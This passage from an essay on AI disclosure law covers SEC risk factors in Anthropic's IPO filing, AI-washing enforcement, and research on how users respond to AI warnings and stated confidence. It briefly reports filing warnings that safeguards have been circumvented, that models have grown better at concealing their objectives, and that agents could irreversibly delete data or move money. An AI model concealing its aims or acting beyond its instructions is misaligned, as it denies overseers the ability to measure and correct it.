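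The evidence supports changing liability and page counts together. Jasmine Wang, who teaches at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Government that disclosure reform and litigation reform have to go "hand-in-hand". The 2020 summary rule left the threat of lawsuits untouched, and the sections kept growing. But Atkins's safe harbor would probably remove only some of the boilerplate, because it covers events that affect most companies, and a lot of boilerplate is standard only within an industry. A software company, for example, would still have reason to copy its competitors' paragraphs about bugs.

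The US Chamber of Commerce supported the safe harbor, but other business groups wanted more. The stock exchange company Nasdaq asked the SEC to state that risk factors are only forward-looking, which could help companies against lawsuits like the one against Funko. The law firm Jones Day proposed treating forward-looking risk factors, and decisions to leave a risk out, as management's opinion. Investors would then have to prove that management didn't believe what it wrote or had omitted facts. This resembles the Supreme Court's test in *Omnicare*, but it would stretch the idea of an opinion to cover things the company never said.

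Investors mostly opposed new protections. The New York City Comptroller's Office told the SEC that "liability drives reliability." CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund, agreed with companies that boilerplate doesn't serve investors, but it opposed replacing company-specific disclosures with a shared set of risks. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, made the best objection. It argued that when many companies share a risk, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do. For example, a war may threaten every manufacturer but be a much greater threat to one with a factory near the front.

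The same proposal and the same objection would apply to AI. Regulators could publish one general statement that AI systems make things up and sometimes sound certain when they are wrong. Providers could link to it and use their own notices for something more useful. But while all AI products share the risk of error, they differ in how often errors happen and on which tasks. A shared statement would therefore help only if providers also had to publish those differences.

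Some companies proposed a page limit on risk factors, and others wanted to drop the summary requirement. A page limit would force companies to choose which risks to disclose, which the summary rule did not. But it would also make each omission legally riskier for them unless the SEC changed the liability rules.

The SEC has acted on these ideas more slowly than it planned. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists an October 2026 target date for a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices", the proposal most likely to include changes to risk factors. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) reports that on November 13 the SEC published a proposal on a different part of its review, executive pay disclosure. That proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would amend six items of Regulation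 S-K, but not Item 105, which governs risk factors.

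## What securities law already makes AI companies disclose

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, publicly filed to sell shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a good test of how much securities law can get an AI provider to admit. Under Section 11, the company is liable for material errors in the final version, even innocent ones.

The risk factors section of Anthropic's IPO filing is very long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, found that it fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, a rival that also sells rocket launches. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, put the section at about 30% of the filing's words. At 240 words a minute, the section takes nearly five hours to read.

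A long risk section isn't in itself evidence of candor, since judges seem to treat long ones more leniently. Companies going public also commonly list a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Some of Anthropic's warnings concern errors and who pays for them. Free Press Journal, citing Reuters, described several on September 30, presumably from a draft that preceded the public filing. Anthropic's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) can work for days with extensive access to a customer's systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes errors more serious, because an agent could delete data or move money in ways that are hard to reverse. It also told investors that the caps on liability in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate".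 Investors therefore got a more honest account of the contract than customers, who usually see only the cap when they read a provider's terms of service.

Anthropic said much less about overreliance on its products. Chakravorti found one passing mention of it and none of deskilling, the loss of skills that people stop practicing. Anthropic did acknowledge that human oversight can fail when people are under pressure to be productive.

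None of the warnings about errors that these journalists quoted includes a measured error rate, and no SEC form requires one. The filing is far more exact about revenue. It states that over twelve months, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and more than 1,900 each brought in at least $1 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Error rates for Claude do exist, including the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis published around the time of the filing.

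### Could a competitor use the same words?

A simple way to find boilerplate is to replace the company's name with a competitor's and see whether the sentence is still true. The table applies this test to six of Anthropic's warnings. Most of the wording comes from Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The last column applies the lesson of *Funko*, that a company shouldn't describe something as a possibility when it has already happened.

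| Warning | Who else could use it unchanged? | Does it admit to something that has already happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Any company that sells agents | No |
| Safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" | Almost any provider | Yes |
| Anthropic's models "write a large and growing share of our code" | A few leading developers | Yes |
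| Models have become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions | A few leading developers | Yes, for the concealment |
| Anthropic's own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" | Any provider, though few have said as much about the risks | No |
| The dispute with the Pentagon could damage Anthropic's reputation however the lawsuits end | Nobody | Yes |

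The warning about safeguards passes only one of the two tests. It is honest about the past, which Funko's warning allegedly was not, but almost any provider could copy it. Investors learn that people have got around Anthropic's safeguards, but not how often or with what results.

The most specific warnings are about politics and research. The warnings closest to a customer's concerns, about agents making mistakes and contracts failing to limit the damage, are so general that OpenAI or Google could use them in their own documents. To make such a warning specific to its own products, Anthropic would need to include a figure, such as how many times in a thousand test tasks its agents did something irreversible that the user hadn't asked for.

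### How candid is the filing?

Nolan called the warnings "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company trying to go public. There is a good case for this view, because these are not standard risk factors. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its best models had shown abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

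The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had nearly the opposite impression. He thought Anthropic had downplayed the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company, and complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

Anthropic used the passive when it wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, which leaves open whether its management shares them. It was candid about what could go wrong, but its sentence about existential risk gives no probability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. Judges weigh an event's probability against its magnitude, so an investor would surely want to know his estimate.

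Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects instead that the filing leaves out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. It mentions job losses, rogue agents and catastrophes, but only as things that might cost Anthropic money. He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, which includes the case of a Polish doctor whose skills eroded from relying on an algorithm. He wants Anthropic to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" that reports who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

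This is a fair description of the filing, but it is mainly a criticism of the law, because the SEC asks for factors that make an investment risky and Anthropic supplied them. Chakravorti's better argument is that Anthropic accepted wider duties as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served those people, and Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. But the law requires the company to give this report only to its stockholders, so a user could not insist on seeing it.

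### What changed before the sale

Anthropic amended the filing several times, and one change shows the disclosure system working well. In the November 2 amendment, it warned that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates technical progress. By November 10, it had amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic had good reason to be careful, because the safe harbor for projections doesn't cover initial public offerings.

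Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 per share. The next day, AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported a price above that range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Evidently 93 pages of risks didn't deter investors, though they may have paid less than they would have without the warnings.

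Comparing Anthropic's warnings with OpenAI's would show which are specific to Anthropic. But OpenAI submitted a draft registration statement confidentially in June 2026 and said it had not decided when to go public, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. The SEC allows confidential submissions, and a company doesn't have to publish its draft until about two weeks before it starts marketing the shares.

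### How accuracy claims reach court

Investors can also sue over what a company has said about its AI. But they usually can't sue over a statement about accuracy until the product has done worse than they were led to expect, the business has suffered, and the share price has fallen, because only then do they have a loss to sue over.

Upstart uses an AI model to predict which borrowers will repay their loans, and its executives had praised the model's accuracy and ability to adapt. In May 2022, as interest rates rose, Upstart cut its revenue forecast and its shares fell by more than half in a day. Shareholders sued, alleging that the model could not properly account for changes in the economy. A 2023 ruling let them proceed with claims about the model's supposed advantage over credit scores. The ruling didn't establish that the model was inaccurate, because a judge at that stage assumes that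 the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

Upstart was unusually exposed because it sells predictions. If its model misjudges borrowers, loans go bad, lenders withdraw and revenue drops within months. Errors in a chatbot's answers may never reduce its maker's revenue. Suppose law firms keep renewing their subscriptions to the fictional legal assistant despite its errors, and the share price doesn't fall. The shareholders then have no case, even though some of the firms' clients may have lost lawsuits because of those errors.

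The SEC can bring a case even if the share price hasn't fallen. Its cases over exaggerated AI claims, often called AI washing, have mostly involved small companies.

| Company | Claim | What the authorities said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | The SEC found that it had no such capability | Settled in March 2024 for $225,000 |
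| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The SEC found the claim false | Settled in March 2024 for $175,000 |
| Presto Automation, which made a voice assistant for drive-through restaurants | The assistant removed the need for people to take orders | The SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help | Settled in January 2025 without a fine |
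| Nate, a shopping app | Its AI completed online purchases | The SEC and prosecutors alleged that workers did this by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder in April 2025 |

The first three companies settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested those findings. In the case against Nate's founder, the government must prove its allegations.

In all four cases, the authorities mainly objected that the AI didn't exist or didn't do the work. That is much easier to prove than a misstated error rate, because an investigator can find the people doing the work in a call center. *Presto* comes closest to a reliability case, because the company misled investors about the share of orders its assistant completed without human help, which is a measure of how well the assistant works.

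The cases against the two advisers are also unusual because the SEC was protecting people who used a financial product, not just people who owned shares in the company selling it. Investment advisers owe duties to their clients, and the SEC enforces those duties. A client of an AI financial adviser therefore has a federal regulator that checks the adviser's claims about AI. The SEC has no similar role in protecting a law firm that subscribes to a research assistant, because the firm is not an advisory client.

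### The proposal to govern AI through the SEC

In October 2025, the economist Ilan Strauss, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and several co-authors proposed making much more use of this system. They run a research project on AI disclosure at the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit. Their proposal has four parts:

- **Guidance on materiality.** The SEC would explain when a company's AI risks are important enough that existing rules already require it to disclose them. It would not need a new rule for this. It issued similar guidance on climate change in 2010 and on cybersecurity in 2018.
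- **Incident reports.** Companies would report serious AI failures soon after they happen. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies must report an attack on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material.
- **A standing section in annual reports.** Companies would have to address AI every year under its own heading, so readers could compare one year with the next and would notice if a company had nothing to say.
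- **Coverage of large private firms.** Some of the most important developers would otherwise have no duty to report at all.

The proposal is appealing because most of the system already exists. The SEC has reviewers, forms and a public database, and executives who sign false reports can be personally liable. A new AI regulator would need years to build the same things. The history of cybersecurity disclosure also suggests that modest guidance can lead to binding rules. SEC staff published guidance in 2011, the commissioners issued their own in 2018, and the rules followed in 2023.

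The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to represent investors' views, made a narrower recommendation in December 2025. It wanted companies to define "artificial intelligence", describe any board oversight of it, and report separately on its material effects on internal operations and on consumers. The last item is the most relevant to reliability, since a provider whose errors were driving customers away would have to discuss them. But because each company would write its own definition of AI, the reports would be easier to understand but no easier to compare.

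The SEC doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. Its chair, Paul Atkins, told the committee that the SEC should rely on its existing principles and resist writing detailed disclosure rules for every "new thing" that affects business. He is also trying to shorten companies' reports, so a mandatory AI section seems unlikely while he is in charge.

### What is material to whom

Even if the SEC adopted the whole proposal, companies would still disclose what matters to investors, which can be very different from what users need. Suppose Anthropic sold the fictional legal assistant and earned $20 million a quarter from it. That would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which Rijo puts at $16,956 million. A reasonable investor might not care if the assistant were wrong on 18% of questions, or even if Anthropic had to withdraw it. But that error rate is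 probably the most important fact about the product for a lawyer about to rely on one of its answers.

The same error rate would probably be material at a start-up that sold nothing else. A rule based on investors' interests would therefore require the most detail about reliability from small specialist companies and the least from the large companies whose products most people use. Investors also need a lot of information that users don't. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases could determine whether its shares are worth anything, but knowing about them doesn't help a user judge whether to trust an answer.

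The two groups' interests overlap in a scandal. If the assistant invented a precedent and an innocent person went to prison, the story could damage the whole company, and investors would want to know that the risk existed. Incident reports would suit such an event well. They are less suited to ordinary errors, because an 18% error rate is not a single event with a date. A provider could file no incident reports all year while its customers received thousands of wrong answers every day.

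Disclosure rules can also lead companies to report too much. After the 2023 cyberattack rule took effect, some companies reported attacks they had not found to be material, apparently to be safe. In May 2024, an SEC official asked them to file such reports under a different heading so that investors could tell which attacks mattered. Small AI failures are far more common than successful cyberattacks, so cautious lawyers could bury serious AI incidents among trivial ones.

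Annual reporting also works better for financial accounts than for software. A single release nearly halved OpenAI's hallucination rate in September 2026, so a figure in an annual report could soon describe a model that few people still used. Quarterly figures would help, but a page that the provider had to update with each release would serve users better.

These problems would be easier to fix than the gap in coverage. Under current law, a private company generally has to start filing public reports once it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with 2,000 holders, or 500 who don't meet the legal tests for wealth or financial expertise. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count, and an investment fund usually counts as one holder however many investors it has, so a developer can become very large without reaching the limit. Congress could replace the head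 count with a test based on revenue or number of users, which would make more sense for AI because a chatbot's errors don't depend on how many people own its maker. Until then, a lawyer choosing between Claude and ChatGPT can look up Anthropic's latest filings but will find none for OpenAI while it stays private.

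## How users respond to AI warnings and expressed confidence

A provider could publish a new error rate with every release and still leave its users no better informed, because a message only works if people notice it, believe it and act on it. The fictional legal assistant could display three kinds of message:

- **A fixed notice**, identical under every answer: "The assistant can make mistakes."
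- **A topic warning**, which appears only with certain questions: "The assistant makes more errors on state procedure."
- **Stated confidence** in one particular answer: "I'm not sure, but the deadline is probably 20 days."

A fixed notice can't help the lawyer choose which answers to check. A topic warning narrows the choice to answers on that topic, and stated confidence can single out one answer. In principle, stated confidence is the most useful of the three, if it is accurate.

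A warning can make people trust an AI's answer less without changing what they do with it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a research review from June 2026, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A lawyer may doubt an answer but rely on it anyway because there is no time to check it. All 18 studies in the review's summary table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people missed it or saw it and did nothing.

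### Fixed notices

The most direct test of a warning used ChatGPT's own wording. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three written cases, each deliberately ambiguous between two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, the students read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

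The title slightly overstates the findings. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous, the trial could show whether the notice changed decisions but not whether it improved them.

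A German experiment in October 2023 measured trust instead. The researchers asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles, and showed them a conversation about it with a chatbot called ChatAI. About half of them also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. Those who read it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the difference was below the minimum that the researchers had decided in advance to count. People's existing attitude to chatbots had a far larger effect on trust than the disclaimer.

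Fifty-five percent of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the information about data sources. Excluding them didn't change the result, so inattention can't fully explain it. But everything the chatbot wrote was correct, so no participant would have benefited from trusting it less.

The most encouraging evidence for general warnings comes from a University of Toronto classroom. *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, describes a spring 2024 study in which 199 computer science students answered a hard database question and could then revise their answers with a GPT-4-based tutor. The tutor often gave bad advice. After using it, students scored an average of 0.10 marks lower, out of one, and were more confident in their answers.

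For some of the students, every reply from the tutor ended with a reminder, such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem". These students lost 0.05 of a mark, and the others lost 0.14, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also wrote somewhat longer messages, perhaps because they explained the problem more carefully, but they did not report trusting the tutor any less. It may have helped that, unlike ChatGPT's notice, the reminder was part of the answer, varied in wording, and appeared while students were working for marks.

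Later experiments suggest that such warnings reduce reliance without improving judgment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested a permanent disclaimer, among other measures, on 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. Blanchard and colleagues report that all the measures reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions, but generally did not help people both use good advice and reject bad advice. The review also describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not make them less susceptible to particular false claims.

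The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers. That seems right, though the effect may not be zero, since experiments of this size could easily miss a small one. Longer instruction may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

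### Who checks

The warning "Check important info" leaves checking to users, so it matters which users do it. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. Participants could open a web search with one click or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

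Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Excluding chatbots and AI summaries, 82 participants opened web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether they checked. The strongest predictor of checking was how much they trusted chatbots in general. They were also somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

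Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something participants had before the task, but they measured it afterward. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three errors probably reported less trust, so the link between trust and checking may partly reflect the effect of checking on trust. Still, nearly three-quarters of the participants either opened an ordinary web page on every question or never opened one. With habits this consistent, a fixed notice would probably have affected few people.

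Checking answers also didn't reliably improve accuracy. People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, though people who consulted another AI tool were. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict, so a web search would probably help more with easier facts. But *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) observed that people verified answers with search engines, the same tools that chatbots use to produce them. A misleading page near the top of the results can therefore distort both the chatbot's answer and the person's check of it.

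### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots have given topic warnings most often about medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to language models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

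The starting point is less reliable than the end point because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's disclaimers were also oddly distributed, appearing in 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can easily do harm.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type of image. Even if the other three 2025 models gave none, a simple average of the four would be about 10%.

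Models still often advise users to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not count. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 questions from real patients to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a medical professional. The models gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases. Both studies included xAI's Grok 3. Sharma and colleagues found no disclaimers in its answers to medical questions, while Reis and colleagues found that 89% of its answers explicitly or urgently referred the patient to a professional.

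The newest figures, from *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), show the same split. They cover 35,055 answers from 41 models to mental health questions. Overall, 11% of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified, and 85% recommended seeing a professional. An AI model counted the disclaimers and referrals, and human coders who checked a sample found somewhat fewer referrals. The table shows results for questions people asked about themselves.

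| Model | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that advise seeing a professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1% | 93% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 91% | 99% |

The 11% doesn't mean that disclaimers have recovered since 2025, because Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, where disclaimers have been relatively common, and a few models account for much of the total. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers. Models also recommended a professional less often when the question read as if a clinician had written it, in 66% of answers instead of 95%, which is sensible if the user really is a clinician.

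Other studies suggest that disclaimer rates depend heavily on the form of the question. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, health disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain but in only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues had found rates as low as 1% to 2% for versions of the same model on chest X-rays. "Largely vanished" therefore fairly describes most recent models' answers to short medical questions, but not every medical use. These rates may differ in consumer apps, where providers add their own instructions to the model.

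It is unclear how much protection users have lost. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 people 15 short medical conversations. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across conversations with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 88% across those without one. The study did not randomize the conversations, which also differed in many other ways, so this is only a rough indication that disclaimers matter less than the medical problem does.

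Participants noticed a lot of bad advice without help, and trusted it about two points less on a seven-point scale. But 36% agreed with an answer the researchers had classed as inaccurate, which attributed a headache with disturbed vision to "probably just eye strain or dehydration".

Neither "I am not a doctor" nor "see a doctor" indicates how often the model is wrong. A physician might also tell a friend to see a doctor, simply because the friend needs an examination. A more informative topic warning would describe the product's own weak spots, such as the fictional assistant's trouble with state procedure. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) that tested something similar. Descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. This is one of the more promising results in the review, although the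 evidence is limited. None of the reviewed studies compared riskier subjects with safer ones in the same experiment, so they don't show how much the choice of topic contributes.

### Confidence in the answer

The argument that a provider is responsible for its product's tone depends on whether people take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people largely do. Participants read language models' answers with explanations and judged how likely the answers were to be right. They overestimated the accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A provider could therefore make its assistant seem more reliable by having it write more.

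The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, roughly the probability it assigned to its answer. People's estimates moved closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fixed notice might lower everyone's estimate by the same amount, which would reduce overconfidence on average without helping people spot the wrong answers.

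*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedging also changes decisions. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers used first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

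The gain in accuracy makes this stronger evidence than a fall in trust alone would be, but it only partly fixed the problem. Yazan and colleagues report that people with access to the AI in that experiment looked things up less than people without it and were less accurate overall.

Small differences in wording may matter a lot. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its answer was meant to be tentative. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, because the survey's design was weak and many of the hedges were probably closer to "It's probably..." than to "I'm not sure". But it suggests that a rule requiring providers to "express uncertainty" would be too vague, since a provider could comply with a "probably" that few users noticed.

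Giving reasons and giving sources also have different effects. Blanchard and colleagues describe a second experiment by Kim and others (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Citing sources was associated with less reliance on wrong answers, apparently because sources make checking easier. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* argues, however, that a model can also get the citation wrong, and that people who treat the presence of a citation as proof won't open it. Both points can be true, since citations help only the people who open them.

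Stated confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated. Some current models have high hallucination rates even though Artificial Analysis told them to answer only if confident, which is indirect evidence that their confidence is poorly calibrated. But a hallucination rate only counts whether a model answered. It doesn't measure how often the model is right when it writes "I'm not sure" or "certainly", and users need that figure to know how much to trust those phrases.

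### Less trust and better decisions

A warning that lowers trust can make decisions worse. The fictional assistant gave 70 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a notice makes the lawyer ignore one answer in ten at random, they lose 7 right answers and avoid about 2 wrong ones.

The notice does more good if it leads the lawyer to check answers rather than ignore them. If the lawyer has time to check 44 of the 88 and picks them at random, they will find 9 of the 18 errors on average. The assistant's confidence labels would help a little. It labeled 68 answers "90% certain", including 17 of the wrong ones, so the lawyer would find about 11 errors by checking 44 answers from that group. The improvement is small because the label covers most of the answers. If the assistant instead hedged on only 30 answers, and 15 of its errors were among them, the lawyer could find those 15 with 30 checks.

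Experiments can make distrust look better than it is, because researchers often include many AI errors. In the Toronto classroom, the tutor's advice mostly did harm, so relying on it less would have raised the students' scores. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbot was wrong half the time, trust helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. If the chatbot had been wrong one time in five, people who trusted it would probably have done better than those who didn't. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, even when it was right.

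The chatbot's warm tone was more clearly harmful. Half the participants used a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis, and they were more likely than the others to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. A provider that displays a careful notice could therefore undo some of its effect by giving the chatbot a friendly style.

Users can also make poor decisions for reasons other than trusting AI too much. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 people used AI models to work out what was wrong with a patient in a written scenario. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. A provider that advertised the 94.9% figure would be telling the truth, but users would learn very little from it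 about how well they were likely to do.

### Months of daily use

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, and Yazan and colleagues' took about 20 minutes on average. A lawyer who asks an assistant 20 questions every working day will see its notice about 5,000 times a year. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of their reminders may wear off, but did not follow the students long enough to find out. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people were as likely to open an ordinary web page for later questions as for earlier ones, which is mildly reassuring, but there were only six questions.

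Regular use could make people either more careful or less. A lawyer who catches the assistant inventing a case will probably remember it, and may learn which questions it handles badly. But most answers are right, so a lawyer who doesn't check usually saves time and suffers no harm. The available data fit both accounts. Among Yazan and colleagues' participants, frequent users trusted chatbots more and also knew more about them. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who knew more tended to do better, while those who trusted more tended to do worse. Frequent users in the German sunscreen experiment were also more trusting. But people who trust chatbots may simply use them more, so these correlations don't show how use affects trust.

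Users' experience with a model can also go out of date. When a release changes the error rate as much as OpenAI's did in September, users who spent months learning how far to trust the old model have to relearn this for the new one, and they probably don't realize it.

The stakes also differ outside the laboratory. Yazan and colleagues' participants earned an extra 10 pence for a correct answer, while a lawyer who files an invented case risks a court sanction. Despite that risk, some lawyers clearly don't check more carefully. A public database by Damien Charlotin, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, had cataloged 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 14, 2026, so notices and the threat of sanctions together have not been enough to stop these errors. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with AI, and notices may have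 prevented other errors.

To measure the effect of a notice in daily use, researchers would need to vary it at random among real users for several months and record which answers those users checked. Providers are best placed to do this because they control the wording and can see whether users open a cited source or ask a follow-up question, though they can't see what users look up elsewhere.

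## Existing law on accuracy claims made to AI customers

A notice that users ignore may still protect the provider in court, and an advertised accuracy figure may mislead customers before they see the notice. The law firm that subscribed to the fictional assistant because of its 5% claim can't sue under securities law. The US rule that best fits the firm's complaint comes from advertising law and is, in one important respect, stricter than the rule against securities fraud.

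### The substantiation rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Since a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn remedy, the FTC has also required substantiation: a seller must have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

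How much evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. A seller who advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests, and one who mentions no evidence still needs a reasonable basis for the claim. To decide what is reasonable, the FTC considers the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would think adequate. A claim that an AI product is "wrong on fewer than 5% of legal questions" would need good evidence, because an error can cause a client to lose a case and a test of a few hundred questions is fairly cheap.

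Justice Kagan reasoned similarly in *Omnicare* that people who hear a claim assume the speaker has looked into it. But the FTC, unlike investors suing under Rule 10b-5, doesn't have to prove scienter. It would therefore have a good case under Section 5 even if the 5% claim came from an engineer's honest spreadsheet error, which would leave investors without one.

Under the substantiation rule, a provider also cannot protect itself by not testing, because a claim made without test results is illegal. A provider that guessed 5% would break the rule even if later tests showed the guess was right.

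The rule is much weaker on enforcement. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a customer the FTC doesn't help has to rely on other law. State consumer protection laws often let customers sue, but they may not let them demand the seller's evidence. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), a California appeals court held that private plaintiffs must prove that an advertising claim is false, and that only public officials can require the advertiser to substantiate it. A law firm in California would therefore have to run its own tests of the assistant, though this is easier than testing a drug.

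The FTC also struggles to get money back for customers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled out the method the agency had mostly used to win refunds. A company that exaggerates its product's accuracy for the first time often just receives an order to stop, and pays penalties only if it breaks that order.

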